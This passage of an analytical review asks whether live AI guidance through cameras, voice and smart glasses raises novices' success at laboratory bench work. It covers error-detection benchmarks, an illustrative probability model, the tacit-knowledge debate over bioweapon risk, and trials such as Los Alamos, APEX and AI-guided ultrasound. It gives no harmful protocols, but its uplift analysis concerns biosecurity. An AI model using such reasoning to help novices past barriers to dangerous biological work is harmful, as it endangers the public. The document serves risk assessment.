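Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, found a similar weakness in two newer tests, which query the model every five seconds. On one of them, a timer that raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step got an F1 score of 0.373 for detecting mistakes, compared with 0.27 for the best published result. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mistakes caught, and a perfect score is 1. The timer did well because the test accepts an alarm within 15 seconds of the mistake, so a model can score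 well while detecting very little. The timer would still be useless as an assistant, since it also failed to confirm any step on time.

Chen also measured how false alarms add up over a step. Qwen3.8-Max, a large general model, raised a false alarm in 53% of the cooking steps that people had done correctly. Even a low false-alarm rate per check becomes a problem when checks are frequent. A one-minute step gets 12 checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 11% of correct one-minute steps would bring a warning (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11).

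Chen then trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, one with a mistake and one without. The two moments came from different steps but were equally far into them, for example 40 seconds, so the model had to rely on the video rather than elapsed time to tell them apart. False alarms fell to 7% of checks, compared with 18% after the same training without the pairs. At 7%, a four-hour session with a check every five seconds would still produce about 200 false alarms.

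The trained model also missed most mistakes, detecting 18% of them on one of the tests. Chen looked at 25 alarms that had counted as correct because they came at the right time. Nine matched the actual mistake, three matched part of it, and thirteen were about a different mistake. A beginner who got one of those thirteen warnings would have been right to stop, but might then have changed something that was already correct.

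**Models against human instructors.** *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used 115 sessions in which a human instructor watched a learner's camera feed and talked them through a task. For each of the instructor's unprompted remarks, annotations recorded when the first signs of a need appeared, when there was enough evidence to act, and when help would no longer be useful. A system's remark could score up to 1 if it had the right content and fell between the first and last of these times, with a higher score the closer it came to the best moment.

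All five AI systems scored below 0.07 on giving necessary help without being asked, including Gemini 3.8 Live, which Google released in September 2026. The human instructors scored above 0.88. Fewer than 17% of the AI systems' remarks were both correct and well timed, compared with more than 83% of the instructors'.

The comparison favours the humans because the scoring relies on what those same instructors chose to say. A helpful remark from an AI system counted as a mistake if the instructor hadn't thought of it. I doubt this explains more than a small part of so large a gap.

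Part of the problem is deciding when to speak. When Zhao and colleagues told Gemini exactly when help was needed, its score for unprompted help rose from 0.06 to 0.26. When they also described what had just happened, it rose to 0.35, so better perception would also help. Letting a model talk more is a poor solution. In one version of the team's own system, a language model decided directly whether to speak. Its score on the recipe tasks rose from 0.05 to 0.12, but it made about 15 unprompted remarks a minute instead of 1.3 and talked over 75% of the user's speech.

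*DIVE* (2026) also marks the earliest moment each mistake becomes visible. This separates slow responses from mistakes that no one could have seen sooner.

### What the camera does not show

Some mistakes at the bench never become visible. A contaminated tube can look exactly like a clean one. A camera can show the reading on a heating block but not the temperature of the liquid in the tube, and a thumb on a plunger but not how hard it is pressing. Other mistakes are visible but hard to see. In a narrow plastic tip, 110 microlitres of water looks much like 100. Dye makes the level easier to see, but the difference is still small and the beginner's fingers may block the view.

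An assistant can sometimes infer a problem from the action that caused it. If a pipette tip touches the bench, the model can recommend a new tip without detecting any contamination. This works only if the camera was pointing at the action, and a head-mounted camera points wherever the wearer is looking.

More equipment helps somewhat. LabOS can take in data from sensors and fixed cameras as well as the glasses. But *LABSHIELD* (2026), which recorded laboratory scenes with cameras on a robot's head, torso and both wrists, reports that some objects were still hidden from some of the cameras.

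Touch is harder to replace. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 12 people who do hands-on scientific work, describes a nuclear physicist who can tell by feel whether a tiny fuel capsule is sitting correctly in a tool. Video doesn't capture that sensation. Similarly, a live assistant can tell a beginner to feel for the resistance at a pipette plunger's first stop, but it can only check whether they found it by looking at the result.

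The camera can't go into some laboratories. One interviewee works in a fusion laboratory that bans outside phones, laptops and paper notebooks to avoid contamination. Another keeps phones and laptops out of the experiment room because their signals may interfere with recordings of brain activity.

### Waiting to be asked, or interrupting

A live assistant can wait to be asked. *Reality Copilot* (Yu, Zhang and Yu, 2026) presents a headset assistant that responds to spoken requests, so a student learning electronics can ask about soldering or wiring without putting down the tools. The paper demonstrates the system but doesn't measure how well it works. An assistant like this raises few false alarms because it rarely speaks unprompted. But a beginner who doesn't know that something is wrong won't ask, which is also the main weakness of text and photo chat.

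Models tend to be better at answering questions than at offering help unprompted. In the recipe tasks used by Zhao and colleagues, their system scored 0.21 when replying to the user and 0.05 when offering help unprompted, though on the HoloAssist tasks it scored about 0.06 for both. Its correct replies typically began a little over a second after the user stopped speaking, fast enough for someone holding a full pipette.

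Eight of the 12 scientists whom Hou and colleagues interviewed leaned towards an assistant that stays in the background until called on and interrupts only for critical errors. Six, including some of the same people, favoured a mixture of this and warnings when a mistake was about to happen, especially a costly one or one that is hard to notice. A materials scientist said that an assistant announcing her mistakes aloud "would drive me nuts", and preferred a flashing light. A neuroscientist didn't want a prompt every 30 seconds, but did want to know if he had forgotten to arm his data collection system.

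The scientists had between 2 and 28 years of experience and were describing tools they had only imagined. They usually know when they need help, which novices often don't. In the sessions studied by Zhao and colleagues, human instructors gave necessary guidance after 13% of completed steps when learners had the recipe in advance and could mostly manage alone, and after 66% when learners depended on the instructor for each step. A beginner might therefore accept, and need, far more interruption than the scientists wanted.

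If the assistant interrupted only for critical errors, it would give fewer needless warnings, but it would also have to distinguish critical errors from minor ones. An extra 10 microlitres of dye in the first transfer makes every later tube too strong, while the same slip in the last transfer spoils only one tube. The assistant therefore has to track which tube the beginner has reached to determine whether the slip is worth an interruption.

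## When should live correction raise a beginner's chance of success?

An assistant that catches some mistakes but also raises false alarms could leave a beginner better or worse off. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, helps show what the outcome depends on.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a beginner follows a plan with a fixed number of steps, and succeeds only if the plan is workable and every step ends up right.

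| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | chance that the plan is workable | 1, then 0.5 |
| n | number of steps | 20 |
| e | chance of an execution error at each step | 0.05 |
| d | share of errors that the assistant catches in time | 0.6 |
| r | share of caught errors that the beginner repairs | 0.9 |
| f | chance that a correct step draws a false alarm | 0.05 |
| h | chance that a false alarm causes a new error | 0.2 |

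Without guidance, a beginner gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance of getting 20 in a row right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so even with a sound plan, the beginner will fail nearly two times in three.

With guidance, a step can end badly in two ways. The beginner may make an error that nobody catches and repairs, which has a probability of e(1 − dr). Or the beginner may do the step correctly, get a false alarm and spoil the work by acting on it, which has a probability of (1 − e)fh. The chance of success for the whole procedure is therefore:

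Success = q[1 − e(1 − dr) − (1 − e)fh]ⁿ

With a sound plan (q = 1) and no false alarms, the beginner repairs 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of errors, so the chance that a step ends badly falls from 5% to 2.3%. Over 20 steps, the chance of success rises from 36% to 63%. False alarms add 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.2, or just under one percentage point, to the chance that each step ends badly, which lowers the chance of success to 52%.

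If only half of plans are sound, success drops to 26% with guidance and 18% without it. Guided beginners are still 1.44 times as likely to succeed, but the difference falls from 16 percentage points to 8. Even an assistant that repaired every execution error and never raised a false alarm could only raise success to q, the share of plans that are sound.

The apparent benefit also depends on the number of steps. With a sound plan, the same assistant raises success from 77% to 85% on a 5-step procedure, from 36% to 52% on a 20-step one, and from 5% to 14% on a 60-step one. The ratio of the two success rates grows with length, but the difference between them is largest for the 20-step procedure. A trial that used a very short or very long task could easily miss the benefit.

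An error rate of 5% per step is high but plausible. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018), a paper on computer storage, draws on figures from NASA, the European air traffic safety organisation and the US nuclear regulator. It gives the usual chance of human error as 0.1% to 10% per opportunity, and 0.1% to 1% for most safety-critical work. Error rates for novices at an unfamiliar bench are presumably near the top of the wider range.

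### When guidance does more harm than good

Guidance helps if a step is more likely to end well with it than without it:

1 − e(1 − dr) − (1 − e)fh > 1 − e

Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves the break-even condition:

edr > (1 − e)fh

The left side is the chance that a beginner makes an error at a step and then repairs it thanks to the assistant. The right side is the chance that the assistant causes an error in a step that was fine. Neither side contains q or n, so a bad plan or a long procedure changes the size of the benefit but can't turn it into harm.

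In the example, the left side is 0.027 and the right side is 0.0095, so guidance helps. It would stop helping if the false-alarm rate, f, rose from 5% to about 14% of correct steps. That margin is small because f is the rate per step, and an assistant may check each step many times. With a check every five seconds, a 1% false-alarm rate per check would cause false alarms in about 11% of correct one-minute steps.

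Catching 60% of errors is also optimistic compared with test results so far. On one set of cooking videos, the best system caught 15% under a tight limit on false alarms. If d is 0.15 and everything else is unchanged, the left side falls to about 0.007 and guidance slightly lowers the chance of success, from 36% to 34%.

The value of h depends on how a warning is phrased and how far the beginner trusts it. A beginner who is wrongly asked to check the level in the pipette tip loses a few seconds, but one who follows a wrong instruction to add more dye ruins the tube. A nuclear fusion scientist interviewed by Hou and colleagues complained that ChatGPT sounds completely certain even when it is wrong. An experienced worker may ignore a confident false alarm, but a beginner has little basis for doing so.

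The same assistant can help a beginner and hinder an expert. Someone who makes errors at only 1% of steps would succeed 82% of the time alone but 75% with the assistant, because there are few errors to repair and just as many false alarms. With these settings, the assistant helps only people who make errors at more than about 1.8% of steps. (An expert might also have a lower h, which would reduce the harm.)

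### Which part of the model a static score measures

A protocol's static score is mainly evidence about q. AISI, for example, marks protocols on the assumption that someone follows them exactly, so its marks don't account for execution errors. Live guidance mainly affects execution, through d, r, f and h.

Suppose one AI model writes a workable protocol 90% of the time but offers no live guidance, while another writes one only 60% of the time but guides the beginner as in the example. Beginners would succeed 32% of the time with the first model and 31% with the second. A test of written protocols alone would score the first model much higher, although the two are almost equally useful.

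A written protocol may also reduce execution errors, for example by warning about a pipette's deeper stop, and a conversation during the work can also repair a plan. If live guidance fixed 40% of the unworkable plans in the example, q would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and success from 26% to 36%. Unworkable plans are common enough for this to matter. Rodriguez and colleagues found that in one task of the trial by Hong and colleagues, only 29 of the 60 participants who had AI and requested materials ended up with a workable plan.

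But live guidance can enforce a bad plan. Suppose a dye protocol wrongly calls for 1,000 microlitres of water, and the assistant compares the video with that protocol. The assistant would tell a beginner who correctly adds 900 microlitres to add more.

A plan that works in one laboratory can also fail in another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, points out in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that differences in water, equipment and local expertise can make a standard protocol fail. A live assistant can get some of this information from video, such as which pipette is on the bench, but not the acidity of the water.

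### Uneven beginners, repeated mistakes and second attempts

The model unrealistically treats steps as independent and beginners as identical. Suppose instead that half of beginners make errors at 1% of steps and the other half at 9%, which keeps the average at 5%. Without guidance, 82% of the careful half and 15% of the error-prone half succeed, or 48% overall. With guidance, success falls to 75% in the careful half and rises to 35% in the error-prone half, or 55% overall. The overall gain is 7 percentage points, compared with 16 when all beginners are identical, even though the assistant and the average error rate are the same. A small average gain can therefore hide a large benefit for the beginners who make the most errors.

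Errors also repeat when they have a common cause. A beginner who misunderstands the plunger will probably get every transfer wrong, so one correction could fix all the later steps. If the assistant had an independent 60% chance of noticing the mistake at each tube, it would catch it by the third tube 94% of the time. But if the beginner's hand blocks the camera, the assistant will probably miss the mistake every time.

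Other errors can't be undone. A neuroscientist told Hou and colleagues that his experiments require about six months of acquiring and training rodents and three months of building implants before surgery. A familiar operation on one brain region usually takes about eight hours, and a labmate's first operation on several regions took closer to 16. If a surgical error kills the animal, even an immediate warning is useless. He judged AI by how much time it would save compared with how much he would lose if it were wrong. In the 20-step example, if a quarter of errors were irreversible, success with guidance would fall from 52% to 45%. The assistant could prevent such errors only by warning before the researcher acts, when it has less information and is more likely to be wrong.

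In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI uses similar arithmetic to argue that AI's help has little effect on long procedures. Olvera points out that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of overall success, and that helping with some of the steps leaves the total very low. The arithmetic is right, since even if help raised three of the seven steps to 90%, the total would still be under 5%.

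The argument is weaker when help reaches every step, as live guidance might, or when the worker can retry a step. In the dye series, a beginner can empty a tube and refill it. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, allowing three independent attempts at each would raise that chance to 87.5% and the chance of completing all seven to 39%. But the beginner has to notice that a step failed before moving on. An assistant that recognises failed steps without explaining them could therefore be quite useful when materials are cheap and attempts are quick.

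### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Whether a beginner can act on good advice is part of a much older argument about tacit knowledge. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, trace the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". They also use three categories from Harry Collins, who studies expertise. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person can learn only by doing. "Collective" tacit knowledge develops when people with different expertise work together.

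One side of the dispute holds that bench skill comes from practice and mentoring. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others and failing under supervision. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get a pipetting task to work. A protocol step may read "pipette gently", but how gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the pipette.

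Ben Ouagrham-Gormley goes further and argues that some know-how is unconscious. An expert may do something essential without being aware of it, and a learner working alongside may pick it up without either of them noticing. If so, asking the expert for better instructions won't help. Her historical evidence comes from Soviet weapons plants, which received detailed protocols and samples but couldn't make the products until the original developers came to help, and one plant took five years.

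Others think the tacit knowledge barrier is exaggerated. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments shouldn't rely on it, because language models can describe many elements of technical success in words. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their work, they propose dividing tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and testing whether models can give guidance on each.

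Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey no longer count know-how as tacit once someone puts it into words. Anything a model explains successfully therefore stops counting as tacit, which makes it hard to tell from the definition alone how much of a barrier remains.

In October 2026 Jia and colleagues, scientists at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued that inexperience at the bench is a weak barrier because training materials for basic skills are widely available, people can become competent within weeks, and many protocols tolerate a fair amount of user error. They estimated that running a protocol in order and recognising common failures each take weeks to months to learn, while adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years. They accepted that expert judgment is a barrier for novices, but argued that some outcomes don't require it.

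Both sides use iGEM, a competition in which student teams engineer biological systems, as evidence. Jia and colleagues cite its 7,500 participants as a sign that young people can learn laboratory skills quickly. Jefferson and colleagues emphasise that senior academics guide the teams and that the biology students tend to do most of the laboratory work. They quote one participant who had hoped to get some laboratory experience but gave up after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics.

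Many iGEM students learn quickly, but they have someone to teach them, so iGEM is poor evidence of how fast a person would learn alone. It may be better evidence of how much good guidance helps, though an AI with a camera and a voice would have to replace the academic.

The two sides also have different work in mind. A Soviet plant trying to produce at industrial scale is a poor comparison for a beginner filling tubes with dye. For basic tasks with a clear measure of success, Jia and colleagues have the stronger case, because a learner can practise until the result is right. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure is harder. According to Hindustan Times, a textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it. Jia and colleagues largely agree, so the remaining dispute is about how often a procedure needs that kind of judgment, which neither side measures.

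Before modern chatbots existed, Revill and Jefferson took a position between the two. They argued that information technology had partly eroded tacit knowledge, but that ignoring what remained of it would distort people's view of the threat.

### What can be said, seen or felt

For live guidance, it is more useful to sort know-how by how a beginner can learn it. Some can be explained in words, some has to be shown or judged by eye, and some has to be learned by feel.

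A pipette's two stops are easy to explain. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, expected AI assistants to help with this kind of unwritten detail and with knowledge spread across several fields, but to do little for the muscle memory of using a pipette. Live guidance can supply anything that can be put into words, but so can text chat if the beginner knows to ask.

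Tests of tacit knowledge mostly cover the part that can be put into words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with questions meant to be obscure to people without the right contacts or hands-on experience. In August 2025, every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. The test may well measure rare knowledge, but someone must already have put that knowledge into words to write the answer options.

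Other know-how is easier to show, such as the angle of a pipette or the look of a well-mixed tube. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with and without AI rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey sterile technique and the appearance of healthy cells better than text does, and that augmented reality might help. The ratings are only opinions, and a YouTube video can't correct anyone, but the ratings suggest that beginners needed visual information they struggled to get from a chat.

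Live guidance probably has the most to add here. An AI could show a demonstration, then point out how the beginner's attempt differs. Olvera, who is generally sceptical about how much AI can help at the bench, accepts that it can give real-time video feedback on how people handle laboratory equipment. Video might even reveal habits that experts don't know they have, although a model would still have to work out which ones matter. Judging by eye is also difficult for current models, which misread many routine laboratory images.

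A camera and a microphone can't pick up touch or smell. Hou and colleagues note that language models also can't learn know-how based on these senses from their training text if nobody has written it down. Olvera gives the example of an experienced worker who notices the faint smell of a contaminated culture before anything looks wrong.

For skills that depend on feel, the limiting factor in the model is often r, the share of caught errors that the beginner repairs. An assistant may correctly say that the beginner pressed the plunger too far, but the beginner may do it again on the next attempt. If r falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in the 20-step example and the assistant still catches as many errors, success with guidance is 35%, about the same as without guidance.

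An assistant can sometimes use a measurement in place of feel. For example, a beginner can practise pipetting water onto a laboratory balance, where 100 microlitres should weigh about 0.1 grams. The weight shows whether the beginner took up too much, so the assistant doesn't need to sense the pressure of the thumb. The beginner still has to learn the movement, but gets feedback after every attempt.

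Automation avoids the problem by having machines do the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. The person making the request needs less practical skill, but skilled people built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some of the equipment when it failed.

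Practice is still the main way for an ordinary beginner to acquire feel, but the formula leaves it out because it covers a single attempt. If practice lowered the error rate from 5% to 2% per step, a beginner with a sound plan would succeed 67% of the time without an assistant, compared with 52% for an unpractised beginner with an assistant. Giving the practised beginner an assistant would add only about one percentage point. If live guidance can do part of a supervisor's job, its largest benefit may be to shorten the weeks that Jia and colleagues think a beginner needs to learn basic techniques alone. A trial of one guided attempt wouldn't measure that benefit.

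## What happened when beginners worked with live guidance?

Few teams have watched beginners use live guidance on real laboratory work. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to, but dropped the attempt before its main study began.

### Red buttons at Los Alamos

While designing their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could receive and produce video, speech and text. The volunteers generally found the tool distracting and ended up relying on its text, although the researchers had thought untrained people might respond better to video and speech than to written instructions. Some volunteers said it interrupted them with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and some had trouble placing the camera to show the workspace clearly.

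The model also explained the equipment poorly. It frequently told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button, which the team called the "red-button problem". A beginner can't easily tell whether the button is hidden, has another colour or doesn't exist. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that such a confident mistake can waste hours and make people more likely to improvise unsafely.

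A written protocol doesn't have to mention buttons, so a good score for written protocols would probably have overstated how much that version of ChatGPT could help a beginner at the machine.

The team then switched to text chat with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Participants could also use its "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a long report. The switch seemed to solve the problem with invented buttons. But participants complained that o1's answers were often too detailed, and that sifting through them slowed the experiment.

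Romero-Severson and colleagues did not measure text against video, so their results don't show that text works better. They describe how volunteers reacted to the video version but give no success rates for it. They also changed the model and the medium at the same time. o1 might have described the machines correctly with a camera and a voice too, or the earlier model might still have invented red buttons in text.

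The volunteers also got only general instructions for using the video version, and its interface was less polished than those of the leading public products. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision, video and voice to be essential to the kind of laboratory assistant that would help unskilled people most.

### Ten people with text chat

In the final study, ten employees had three days to get laboratory bacteria to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The team randomly gave five of them o1 and the internet, and the other five the internet without AI. Everyone could make two attempts, and an instrument then checked whether the samples contained proinsulin. The study's table of individual results gives these totals:

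| Outcome | o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Luck could easily explain the risk ratio of 3 in the first row. Four of the ten people finished at the first attempt. If the AI made no difference, the same four would have finished in either group, and random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about one time in four.

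The lead also shrank from two people to one when everybody could try again. In each group, one person finished the whole procedure and still had no detectable product, so finishing wasn't a reliable sign of success.

Most first attempts that failed did so on the second day. Among those who reached it, three of the four people without AI and two of the five with AI failed that day. Everyone who passed the second day also passed the third. Because this one stage decided most of the outcomes, a live assistant that helped only on the first or third day would have made little difference.

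Experts also helped participants who said they were stuck, for instance with wording another question to ChatGPT, and gave brief advice before a second attempt. This was sensible in a pilot, where the team wanted to see people attempt as much of the procedure as possible, but it meant that both groups could get live guidance from a person. The help may have narrowed the gap between the groups if the people without AI needed it more. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore warn against taking the success of volunteers without AI at face value. They describe their results as consistent with uplift and say a larger study would have to measure its size.

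### LabOS and the one-week claim

The boldest claim for live guidance at a biology bench is about LabOS, the smart-glasses system. According to Scientific American, junior scientists with one week of LabOS training got results virtually indistinguishable from those of experts when raising the amount of a certain protein in cells. "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor," said Le Cong, the Stanford bioengineer who co-leads the project.

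The published data behind this claim are limited. Cong and colleagues first had expert scientists do the procedure while LabOS recorded how they worked. LabOS then used this record to guide and train junior scientists through the glasses. Measurements of the protein showed that the juniors achieved "over 80% efficiency". This figure apparently describes how well the procedure worked on the cells, not the share of juniors who succeeded.

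The paper does not report how many juniors took part, and it had no comparison group doing the same procedure without LabOS. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the result came from live guidance and how much from a week of practice, the written protocol or the juniors' earlier training. A new laboratory member would normally spend that week learning from a colleague, and might do just as well.

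A junior scientist isn't necessarily a novice, since a doctoral student may be new to one procedure but have years of pipetting experience. Testing the assistant on that student would be like running the dye series with someone who already knows about the plunger's two stops and only needs the volumes. The assistant might help that person a great deal, but it wouldn't have to teach them how to use a pipette.

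Cong and colleagues also recorded an experienced researcher working with stem cells. They suggest that the recording could help coach a novice through the same experiment, but don't report a novice completing it. Kourosh Darvish, a scientist at the University of Toronto who was not involved, told Scientific American that the work was promising but that the field needs common standards for validating such systems.

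The result is still worth something, because the procedure was demanding and a measurement of the cells confirmed that it had worked.

### Beginners in a cleanroom

A Harvard study did include beginners who worked without live guidance. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, tested a system called APEX in a cleanroom, a dust-free laboratory where people make microscopic devices on thin discs of silicon. The user wears mixed-reality goggles, which show the real room with instructions and warnings laid over it. Several copies of Google's general-purpose Gemini models split the tasks of planning the work, describing what the camera shows, identifying the current step and checking for errors.

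Before a beginner starts, experts record themselves doing the same work, and APEX matches the recordings to the steps of the written procedure. It can then compare what the beginner is doing with what an expert did at the same step.

Lin and colleagues compared experts, beginners with APEX and beginners with only the operating manual. One task was reactive-ion etching, which uses an electrically charged gas to remove material from the disc. Beginners with only the manual hesitated, made mistakes or did steps in the wrong order, and none finished in the time an expert took. Beginners with APEX matched the experts' performance in their first session.

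Another task was spin-coating, in which the machine spins the disc to spread a liquid into a thin, even film. Beginners with APEX made a film within the target thickness range on their first attempt. Those with only the manual either failed to make a continuous film or made one of completely the wrong thickness. The last task was photolithography, which uses light to print a pattern on the disc. Beginners with APEX produced patterns comparable to the experts', while those with only the manual failed to finish or produced distorted patterns.

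These differences are large, but they come from very few people. Lin and colleagues don't state how many took part, but their graphs of progress over time use a solid and a dashed line for different people, which suggests about two per group. The three thickness measurements for each film come from different places on the same disc, so they are evidence that the film was even, not that three beginners succeeded.

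The comparison also combines several kinds of help. An operating manual describes what a machine can do. APEX gave people a procedure written for the task with the right settings, cues drawn from expert demonstrations, and corrections during the work. In the dye series, the equivalent would be giving one group the pipette's leaflet and the other a full protocol and a coach. Some of the people who failed with the manual might have succeeded with the procedure on paper, or by typing questions to Gemini. The experiment therefore can't show how much the live guidance contributed.

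APEX suggests a way around the red-button problem. Its models use information about the particular cleanroom, including the equipment for each step and the measured strength of a lamp, and keep a record of what the user has done so far. Lin and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed. The full version was 41% more accurate at identifying the current step than one that had the plan and a description of the current scene but no memory of earlier scenes.

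APEX also recognised mistakes more accurately than a model that received only the list of steps and the current image. Lin and colleagues chose four serious errors in the etching task, such as opening the chamber too early. APEX recognised them with an average accuracy of 96%, and the other model's accuracy was lower by 26% to 60%, depending on the type of error. In one case, a user entered 100 watts for 10 seconds where the procedure called for 50 watts for 30 seconds, and APEX flagged the error.

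So a test of a general model on its own could badly understate what the model can do inside a system like APEX. But building such a system requires people who know the work. Experts wrote the procedures and made the recordings, and a beginner working alone with a chatbot would have neither.

The 96% may also be hard to match at a biology bench, where many mistakes are brief hand movements rather than wrong settings that stay visible on a display.

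### Ultrasound, where untrained hands get live directions

No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have randomly assigned beginners at a biology bench to either live video guidance or text from the same model. Hands-on trials of any kind are uncommon, and Hong and colleagues found that the earlier ones were no larger than pilots. The best controlled evidence on live guidance comes from medicine, much of it from heart ultrasound.

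To take these images, a person holds a probe against the patient's chest, then slides, tilts and turns it until the screen shows one of several standard views. A small movement can lose the view. People usually learn this kind of hand skill from a teacher standing next to them.

Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms*, recruited eight nurses at two hospitals who had never done a heart ultrasound. Each nurse scanned 30 patients, 240 in total, and tried to capture ten standard views by following live software instructions for moving the probe. Cardiovascular Business reports that 98.8% of the scans were good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber and to check for fluid around the heart, and 92.5% were good enough to assess the size of the right-hand chamber.

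This success rate is much higher than any reported for beginners at a bench. The patients were ordinary people whose bodies vary a good deal, though only eight people did the scanning. But the study had no comparison group of nurses scanning without the software, so it can't show how many usable scans they would have got with, say, a short course and a printed guide.

Later studies have mostly kept this design. Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, also tested nurses without ultrasound experience on ten heart views, at two medical centres and without random assignment. The review *Advances in bedside imaging* describes a lung study at several hospitals in which scans by health workers with AI support did not differ significantly in diagnostic quality from scans by expert sonographers. Another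 review, *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, reports that these health workers had no earlier ultrasound experience.

A hospital mainly wants to know whether a guided beginner is good enough, and an evaluator with a safety threshold may want to know the same thing. Comparing guided beginners with experts answers that question, but measuring uplift requires comparing them with beginners who don't have the software.

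*Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of 38 hospital doctors in training, none of whom had taken the hospital's ultrasound elective. For two weeks, two groups of 19 had the same portable ultrasound device and online lessons, but only one group's device gave live directions for moving the probe. The doctors used the devices as they saw fit during their normal work, about five times each on average.

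Before and after the two weeks, every doctor had to get five standard views of the same person's heart. At the start, the typical (median) time was 239 seconds in the group that would get guidance and 264 seconds in the group that would use an ordinary device. Afterwards, the guided group took 151 seconds, while the unguided group was no faster than before, at 267 seconds.

The guided group also took better images. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored each view from 1 to 5, and the median total was 15 out of 25 for the guided group and 11 for the unguided group. At the final test, the guided doctors failed to get a view once, compared with eight times for the unguided doctors. The guided doctors had failed more often at the start (18 times against 4), so they weren't simply more skilled to begin with. Their median total still averages only 3 points out of 5 per view.

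The gain in speed came almost entirely from two difficult views. On one of them, the guided doctors took 39 seconds and the other doctors took 84. The groups' times did not differ significantly on the other three views, so a trial that tested only those easier views might have shown no benefit from live guidance.

### Help during the task, or a skill that lasts

Kumar and colleagues gave both tests on a different brand of ultrasound device from the one the doctors had been using, to find out whether the skill transferred. The faster times therefore seem to reflect what the guided doctors had learned rather than directions they were following during the tests.

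Studies of smart glasses often don't separate finishing a task with the glasses on from remembering the skill later, applying it to a new case and working without the glasses. *From Seeing to Acting* recommends that they do. APEX's beginners did well while wearing the goggles, but the published results don't include a test without them.

If a person can use the assistant every time they work at the bench, it makes little difference whether they remember anything. If they can't, perhaps because the laboratory bans cameras or the company closes their account, they have to rely on what they have learned. Teaching a person could also be riskier than guiding them, because they keep the skill even if the developer withdraws access to the model.

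Quick feedback may explain why the guided doctors learned more. One scientist told Hou and colleagues that a supervisor might look at hand-built devices a week after they were built and only then point out that one wasn't sturdy enough. By then it is hard for the builder to remember what they did differently. With the ultrasound software, the doctors found out within a fraction of a second whether a movement had improved the image.

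The evidence on learning is still limited. The trial by Kumar and colleagues lasted two weeks at one hospital and tested doctors on one healthy volunteer's heart, and 33 of the 38 doctors completed it. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, finds that more recent randomised trials support gains in speed or image quality for beginners with live guidance, but notes that most studies involve only short training and rely on experts to judge whether an image is adequate.

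### Live tutors in simulated surgery

In surgery, the randomised trial *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* compared live AI feedback with a human teacher. Each of the 97 medical trainees spent 90 minutes on a simulator, practising on five tumours and then removing a realistic brain tumour. During the work, 33 trainees got real-time feedback from AI, 32 had an expert teaching them in person and 32 had no feedback.

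On a combined performance score, the AI group scored 0.27 points higher than the group without live feedback (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.43) and 0.33 points higher than the group with an expert human teacher (0.17 to 0.49). If both gaps are taken literally, trainees with a teacher did slightly worse than those with no live feedback, which is odd.

Experts who didn't know who had taught whom also rated the operations. They gave the AI group an average of 4.30 and the human-taught group 4.11, but the difference was not significant. The AI may have corrected the particular movements that counted towards the combined score, while the human teachers also paid attention to other things. I trust the blind ratings more, and they suggest that the AI was about as good a teacher as the expert. That is still a strong result for software that can coach any number of people at once.

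A laboratory trial could have the same problem. If an assistant corrects departures from a protocol and the researchers count departures, guided beginners will score well whether or not their experiment works. Measuring the strength of the dye in each tube avoids this.

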